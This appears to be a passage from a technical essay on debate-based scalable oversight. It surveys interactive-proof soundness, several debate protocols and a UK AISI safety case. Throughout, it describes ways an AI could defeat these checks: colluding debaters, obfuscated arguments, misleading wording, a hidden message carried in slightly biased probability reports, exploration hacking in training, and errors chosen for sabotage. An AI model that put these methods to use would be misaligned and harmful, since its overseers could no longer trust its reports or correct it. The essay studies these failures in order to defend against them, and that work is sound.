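Even harmless inconsistency in the lawyer's answers can make the verifier reject an honest prover. Suppose the lawyer gives a different answer on 1 per cent of the clauses when asked again. A verifier that checks 460 of the prover's answers against the lawyer's and rejects at the first mismatch will then reject an honest prover with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The same happens if the prover is an AI system that predicts the lawyer's answers and is right 99 per cent of the time. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but it would then need more than 3,000 checks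 to tell this honest prover from one that lies about a further 1 per cent of the clauses.

Persuasion is a more serious problem because it lets the prover influence the oracle. If the lawyer reads the prover's arguments before answering, the verifier no longer learns what the lawyer would have said without them. Designers can prevent some of this by showing the lawyer only a clause and a neutral question about it. Chen and colleagues' protocols allow this because the prover sends its messages to the verifier. Arguments elsewhere in the conversation then can't cause a wrong answer.

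But in the contract example, the AI system wrote the clauses. It could word them so that a lawyer would misjudge them however carefully the verifier phrased its questions. The prover could then report the lawyer's answers truthfully and pass every check.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses a similar problem in protocols where two AI systems debate. Whether people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions depends on which questions are counted. A person who is wrong about one in a thousand ordinary questions may be wrong about most of the questions that trained AI systems end up asking. Errors may cluster even without manipulation. If lawyers are wrong about 1 per cent of legal questions, that 1 per cent could include nearly everything that matters in a particular marine insurance dispute.

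A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's answers with. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, which gives some idea of ε if one also knows which questions will come up. For the bank, a panel of senior lawyers could review a sample of the first lawyer's decisions and estimate how often the lawyer misjudges clauses in today's contracts. The panel couldn't estimate this for clauses written by a more capable system looking for wording to exploit, so this part of the evidence does depend on the strength of the adversary.

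## What oversight by debate has to assume

If one AI system can word a contract so that a lawyer misjudges it, an equally capable system might be able to show the lawyer what is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based their 2018 proposal, called debate, on this idea. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person judges which won, and training rewards the winner. The two are usually copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. No human player could have told AlphaZero which moves to make, but a person can easily check who won a finished game.

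The debater that makes a claim is the proponent, and the one that disputes it is the challenger. Both are provers in the usual sense, and the judge is the verifier.

### Why two provers succeed where one fails

One prover can't convince a verifier that a lawyer would approve all 2⁴⁰ possible contracts, because the verifier would almost certainly miss a single bad one. If a challenger names the bad contract, the verifier only has to ask the lawyer about that one.

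Debate can settle every question in PSPACE in a similar way, because two opposed debaters can play it out as a game of moves and replies. Suppose the claim is that there is a contract the lawyer would uphold in every dispute. The proponent supplies a contract, the challenger supplies a dispute, and the judge asks the lawyer about that pair. If the claim is true, the proponent can supply such a contract; otherwise, the challenger can respond to any contract with a dispute in which the lawyer would not uphold it. A claim with a longer chain of "there is" and "for every" takes more turns, but the judge still asks the lawyer only one question.

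Without an oracle, debate before a polynomial-time judge covers PSPACE, the same class as one-prover interactive proofs. Debate's advantage is that it still covers PSPACE when the answers depend on human judgement. A debate ends with a question about an actual contract, which a lawyer can answer, so the method works with any oracle. The sum-check protocol instead ends at points such as x₁ = 7, which don't correspond to any contract a lawyer could judge.

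### A debate over a million steps

Suppose a bank's archive contains 2²⁰ (1,048,576) clauses, and a program goes through them in order, counting those the lawyer would approve. The proponent claims the final count is 1,000,000, but the true count is 999,999.

1. The proponent states the count at the halfway point, after 524,288 clauses.
2. The challenger picks one of the two halves to dispute.
3. They repeat these steps with the chosen half until only one clause is left.

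The count starts at 0, which is correct, and ends at 1,000,000, which is false. Suppose the proponent says the count was 500,200 at the halfway point. The challenger picks the second half if that is true and the first half if it is false. Whatever number the proponent gives, the chosen half starts with a correct count and ends with a false one.

After 20 halvings, one clause remains. The proponent might claim that the count rose from 731,406 to 731,407 at this clause, although the lawyer would reject it. The judge asks the lawyer, and the challenger wins. A random check of 460 clauses would have had about a 0.04 per cent chance of finding the error.

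A dishonest challenger can't use the same method to defeat a true count, because if the proponent is honest, the counts and the last step are all correct whichever half the challenger picks.

The judge needs only 20 intermediate counts and one answer from the lawyer, but the honest debater has to know the correct counts. That means predicting the lawyer's answer to every clause, which takes about as much work as running the program. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the debate would need only 1,000 halvings, but no physical debater could work out the state at the halfway point. The PSPACE theorem covers such computations because it assumes that the honest debater, like the dishonest one, has unlimited computing power.

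### The guarantee depends on an honest debater

The two kinds of soundness look alike until one asks which provers they cover. Suppose the claim is false.

- In an interactive proof, for every prover P\*, Pr[V accepts after questioning P\*] ≤ ε.
- In a debate, for every proponent A\*, Pr[V accepts after A\* debates B] ≤ ε, where B is a challenger that follows the honest strategy.

The debater on the correct side, whether proponent or challenger, has an honest strategy that wins with high probability against every opponent. The verdict is therefore probably right if that debater plays it.

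The theorem gives no guarantee if neither debater plays the honest strategy. In the archive debate, both systems might wrongly predict that the lawyer would approve the disputed clause, so neither would object. Or the challenger might collude with the proponent by picking a half in which every count is correct. The judge would check the last step, find it correct, and accept the false total.

The earlier bound on the probability of a wrong "yes" therefore needs another term. It was c + v + ε, where c was the chance that the formal claim is wrong and v the chance that the verifier doesn't run as specified. Let h be the chance that the challenger fails to play the honest strategy against a false claim. The bound becomes

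c + v + h + ε.

Repeating the debate reduces ε but does not necessarily reduce h. If two copies of a model share a blind spot that covers 2 per cent of questions, 100 debates on one of those questions may all end the same way.

Designers make the provers in a debate compete to give the challenger a reason to be honest. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the challenger earns the reward by exposing a false claim. But even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it.

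### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power, while still allowing the dishonest debater to have it. Their theorems cover computations of T steps that may consult human judgement. In the basic version, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, not much more than the computation itself takes. The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with T. The archive debate is an example of their simplest protocol.

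In another version, the proponent writes out all the steps, the challenger points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. This version also allows cross-examination. Separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating, so a debater that keeps changing its account will contradict itself.

People don't always give the same answer, so the main theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to collect the existing studies, exclude any with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. The proponent carries out the plan and claims that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study.

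The debaters then draw a random number together to decide whether the debate will treat the study as flawed. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. With 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. The draw is fair if either number is random and the other was chosen without knowledge of it, which is why separate copies of the debaters supply them. If the challenger thinks 0.75 is the wrong figure, it can stop the debate, and the judge asks human raters about that study.

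Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires the computation to be stable. If changing the judge moves the probability of each answer by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must move by at most Kδ, where K is a constant.

For instance, a program that picks one of 1,000 clauses at random and outputs the lawyer's opinion of it has a K of about 1. A program that outputs "safe" only if the lawyer approves all 1,000 is much less stable. If the lawyer approves each clause with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the program outputs "safe" about 37 per cent of the time. Raising each probability by 0.001 makes it output "safe" every time, so K must be at least 630.

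The number of human answers required grows with K². Even when K is 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A proof designed to keep this number down could probably make it much smaller. The theorem's main achievement is that the number does not grow with the length of the computation.

The theorem is also limited to computations that a person could in principle check by reading a full record of them, and it requires the honest debater to predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human answers to some questions are wrong.

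### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped debate would work even when a model knew something whose full justification was far too long to read, because the debaters would show the judge only the part that mattered. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often make an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, but so long that neither side could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

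Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows it is composite, but suppose neither debater can find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show the number is prime picks some X and argues as follows.

1. The number has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no smaller prime factor from X upwards either.
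3. Therefore it is prime.

The challenger knows that one of the first two statements is false, but not which one. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, so it has to guess at each halving. In a debate with 20 halvings, it would reach the false step about once in a million attempts, and this debate might need a thousand halvings.

The judge can't side with a challenger just for saying there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say this about an honest argument. Someone who argues that RSA-2048 is composite may need a long proof that the primality test is reliable, and an opponent can insist that one of the proof's steps is wrong. Whether the challenger is honest or not, nearly every step the judge might examine would be correct.

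Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, which involved things like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions.

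A debater can use this method without knowing where the errors are. It picks, say, 20 subclaims that would support its answer, each with about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about ten of them are likely to be false, and someone who assumes all 20 can easily defend it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. The second condition is much the same as the robustness that one-prover protocols require.

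Whether obfuscation is a problem of soundness or completeness depends on how the judge responds to it. If the challenger loses whenever it can't find the error, the judge accepts false claims and soundness fails. If the judge rejects all long, fragile arguments, the debate stays sound, but the judge also rejects many true claims. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since nobody had denied that a judge could stay sound by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated.

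Barnes seems right about this. But if a model's best plans can be justified only by long, fragile arguments, a sound judge will reject them along with the bad ones, and people who need an answer may be tempted to relax the rule.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger becomes an estimator, which doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
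2. The estimator gives the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier ones are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. The judge checks whether the new estimates are consistent with the old one, and at the end decides whether the last subclaim is true.

The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. In the RSA-2048 debate, the estimator might assign a 50 per cent chance to the number having no factor below X and, if it has none there, a zero chance to it having none from X upwards. Together these estimates correctly imply that the number is certainly not prime. To gain on average, the prover has to know whether 50 per cent is too high or too low, and so whether there is a factor below X.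 Otherwise it can only guess, and its average reward is zero.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report a general proof of this. Even if the estimator can't find the flaw, it can efficiently find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the true ones. A dishonest prover's average reward is therefore close to zero, but an honest one can earn a positive reward if its argument is stable.

Stability is necessary because an estimator can also be dishonest. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all needed. If the estimator gives each one a 99 per cent chance, the whole claim gets only 37 per cent. The estimator is then badly wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, which may be too little for the prover to exploit. By contrast, if any two of three independent pieces of evidence are enough, giving each a 90 per cent chance still makes the claim 97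 per cent likely.

Stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know how often real questions have such evidence. Without that evidence, the protocol still gives dishonesty no advantage, but it may fail to establish true answers. Barnes therefore doubts that the protocol does much to solve the original problem. As she understands the stability condition, it excludes any proof in which every step has to be right, such as a long proof that a primality test works.

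Irving also requires the prover and estimator to have similar knowledge and computing power, as two copies of one model would. He sums up this condition as "B knows what A knows". If the prover is stronger or very different, it may be able to work through an argument that the estimator can't follow. This is a clear case of the strength reading, because the stronger prover could win without spying, altering anything or breaking the rules.

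### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that avoids this dependence on strength. The proponent divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

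Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the proponent says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proponent has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of finding a misreported paper. If the proponent had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, misreporting one could decide the result, and the challenger's minimum chance of finding it would fall to 2 per cent.

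The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of changes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

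If the challenger picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, it picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, it catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates reduce the chance of missing the lie to at most 1 per cent. Checking the whole tree, with 99 subclaims at every branch, would involve 970,299 final questions.

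This guarantee holds for each question, however strong the proponent is, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. The estimator's best strategy may also depend on the prover's.

| Protocol | What the challenger needs against a false claim | What the argument needs | Limit on the dishonest debater's strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original debate | Enough computing power for any problem in PSPACE | Steps that a judge can check | None |
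| Doubly-efficient debate | Time to redo the computation | A record that a person could check, and stability if answers vary | None |
| Prover-estimator debate | Knowledge and computing power similar to the prover's | Stability, or true claims may fail | About equal to its opponent |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | An understanding of how the subclaims fit together | Low sensitivity at every level | None |

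In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. For a simple rule such as a majority, an ordinary program could do the challenger's job by calculating the weights and drawing at random. The verifier could run that program itself, so soundness would no longer depend on a second AI system being honest. Li and colleagues treat the challenger and judge as a single checker in one of their proofs.

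The drawback is that the protocol can't use a single decisive flaw, which was the main advantage of having an opponent. Unless the limit on ρ were at least 1,000, it would reject an argument that fails if any one of 1,000 clauses is bad. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every level has sensitivity ρ, the number of human answers, or predictions of them, that a checker needs grows as ρᵈ.

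### What the judge learns besides the verdict

Even when the verdict is right, the debaters influence what the judge reads. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments may win a debate. A debater can choose among them to pursue another aim without losing. For example, a system defending a contract might have ten true and relevant things to say, and choose the ones that make the lawyer judging the debate think badly of a competitor.

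Holland and colleagues study a measurable case, in which a debater reveals information unrelated to the question. They use the doubly-efficient protocol in which the proponent reports probabilities. The judge accepts small errors in these probabilities because human answers vary. When K is 1, the error can be up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

Suppose the true probability is 50 per cent at every step. The proponent could report 50.1 per cent each time to convey a hidden "yes", or 49.9 per cent to convey a hidden "no". A challenger that disputed one of these reports would almost certainly lose. But each step comes out as 1 with the reported probability, so a million steps would produce about 501,000 ones for "yes" and 499,000 for "no", give or take about 500. Someone could recover the message from the number of ones alone about 98 per cent of the time.

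Holland and colleagues calculate that the information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little. They propose having the challenger compare reports over several rounds and look for a persistent bias, but this gives the judge more work and limits only this kind of signal. The result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how often AI systems do this or how much it affects people. It does show that a correct verdict and nearly accurate reports don't limit what else a debate conveys.

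The classical protocols leave much less room for this. In the sum-check protocol, the polynomial g and the verifier's earlier draws determine every message an honest prover should send, and the verifier would probably reject a prover that sent anything else. Debates in ordinary language give an honest debater far more choice, so the soundness guarantee covers less of what happens to the judge. This favours the view that the exception covers only part of the evidence.

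### The assumptions in a safety case

In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in this case is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. It might work for 12 hours, send back something like a research paper, and be reset. UK AISI had prover-estimator debate in mind, though other protocols could replace it.

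The argument for oversight by debate has four main steps. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. The second is that debaters playing those strategies give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. The third is that the error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues. The fourth is that a small number of errors can't cause a disaster.

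One can group the assumptions behind these steps by whether they concern the claim, the verifier or the provers, and ask which of the three views each assumption favours.

| Assumption | Concerns | View it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuing every possible argument, with human judges at the end of each, would usually lead to the truth | Claim | Covers only part of the evidence |
| Small errors in probabilities don't change the answer | Claim | Real exception, if the protocol gives no answer otherwise |
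| A low error rate is enough for safety | Claim | Covers only part of the evidence |
| Human judges don't make large systematic errors | Verifier | Covers only part of the evidence |
| The model that stands in for the judges represents them accurately and doesn't collude | Verifier | Assumes something about the adversary |
| The data centre stays isolated, and resets and retraining work | Verifier | Assumes something about the adversary |
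| Efficient honest strategies exist, and training finds them | Provers | Assumes something about the adversary |
| Debaters don't avoid good strategies on purpose | Provers | Assumes something about the adversary |

The stability assumption does the least to weaken the case for a real exception. UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate gives no answer when this assumption fails, so the system becomes less useful but not unsafe.

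The first assumption could fail if a debater uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim would look correct to a judge who saw only that subclaim, even if the whole argument was invalid. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The assumption about human judges is harder to test. UK AISI suggests trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, but people may make different mistakes on other questions. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always found positive claims more probable. Irving replied that systematic bias could make the answer wrong even if one pursued every line of argument in full. His example was AI safety research, which many organisations plan to oversee with such methods, and where people love to be optimistic about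 new safety schemes.

Asking people during training would be slow, so the sketch uses a model that imitates them. This makes part of the verifier a trained model, which might misrepresent human judgement to help the system it is judging. UK AISI hopes tests could show that the model can't do this, since it doesn't need to be more capable than people, but leaves open whether such tests would be convincing.

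A low error rate is enough only if serious harm would take many wrong actions. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions before its next round of training and gets 1 per cent wrong, or 20 on average. UK AISI cautiously assumes that a hostile system would choose its errors to do as much damage as possible. The agent would then be safe only if sabotage took many more than 20 bad actions and copies of the agent couldn't coordinate across resets. The sketch therefore doesn't apply where one action could be disastrous.

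The assumptions about the provers are the furthest from the classical theory. A model might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, avoiding certain good strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a challenger might never use an effective objection. Its results would then stop improving, and it could appear to have reached its best strategy. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this, such as training the challenger further while keeping its opponent fixed, but says nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

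UK AISI doesn't think that current techniques could support a strong safety argument of this kind, though it hopes that research will improve them. In a public debate with Irving in August 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he didn't expect current human institutions to be able to align superhuman AI (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. The debate theorems can't settle this dispute, because they assume a reliable judge and an honest debater.

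Unlike interactive proofs, most forms of debate are sound only if one debater is both honest and capable. But both debaters may be copies of the model whose honesty is in doubt. Li and colleagues' protocol largely avoids this assumption when a simple program can act as the challenger, but only for arguments that don't depend on any single judgement.
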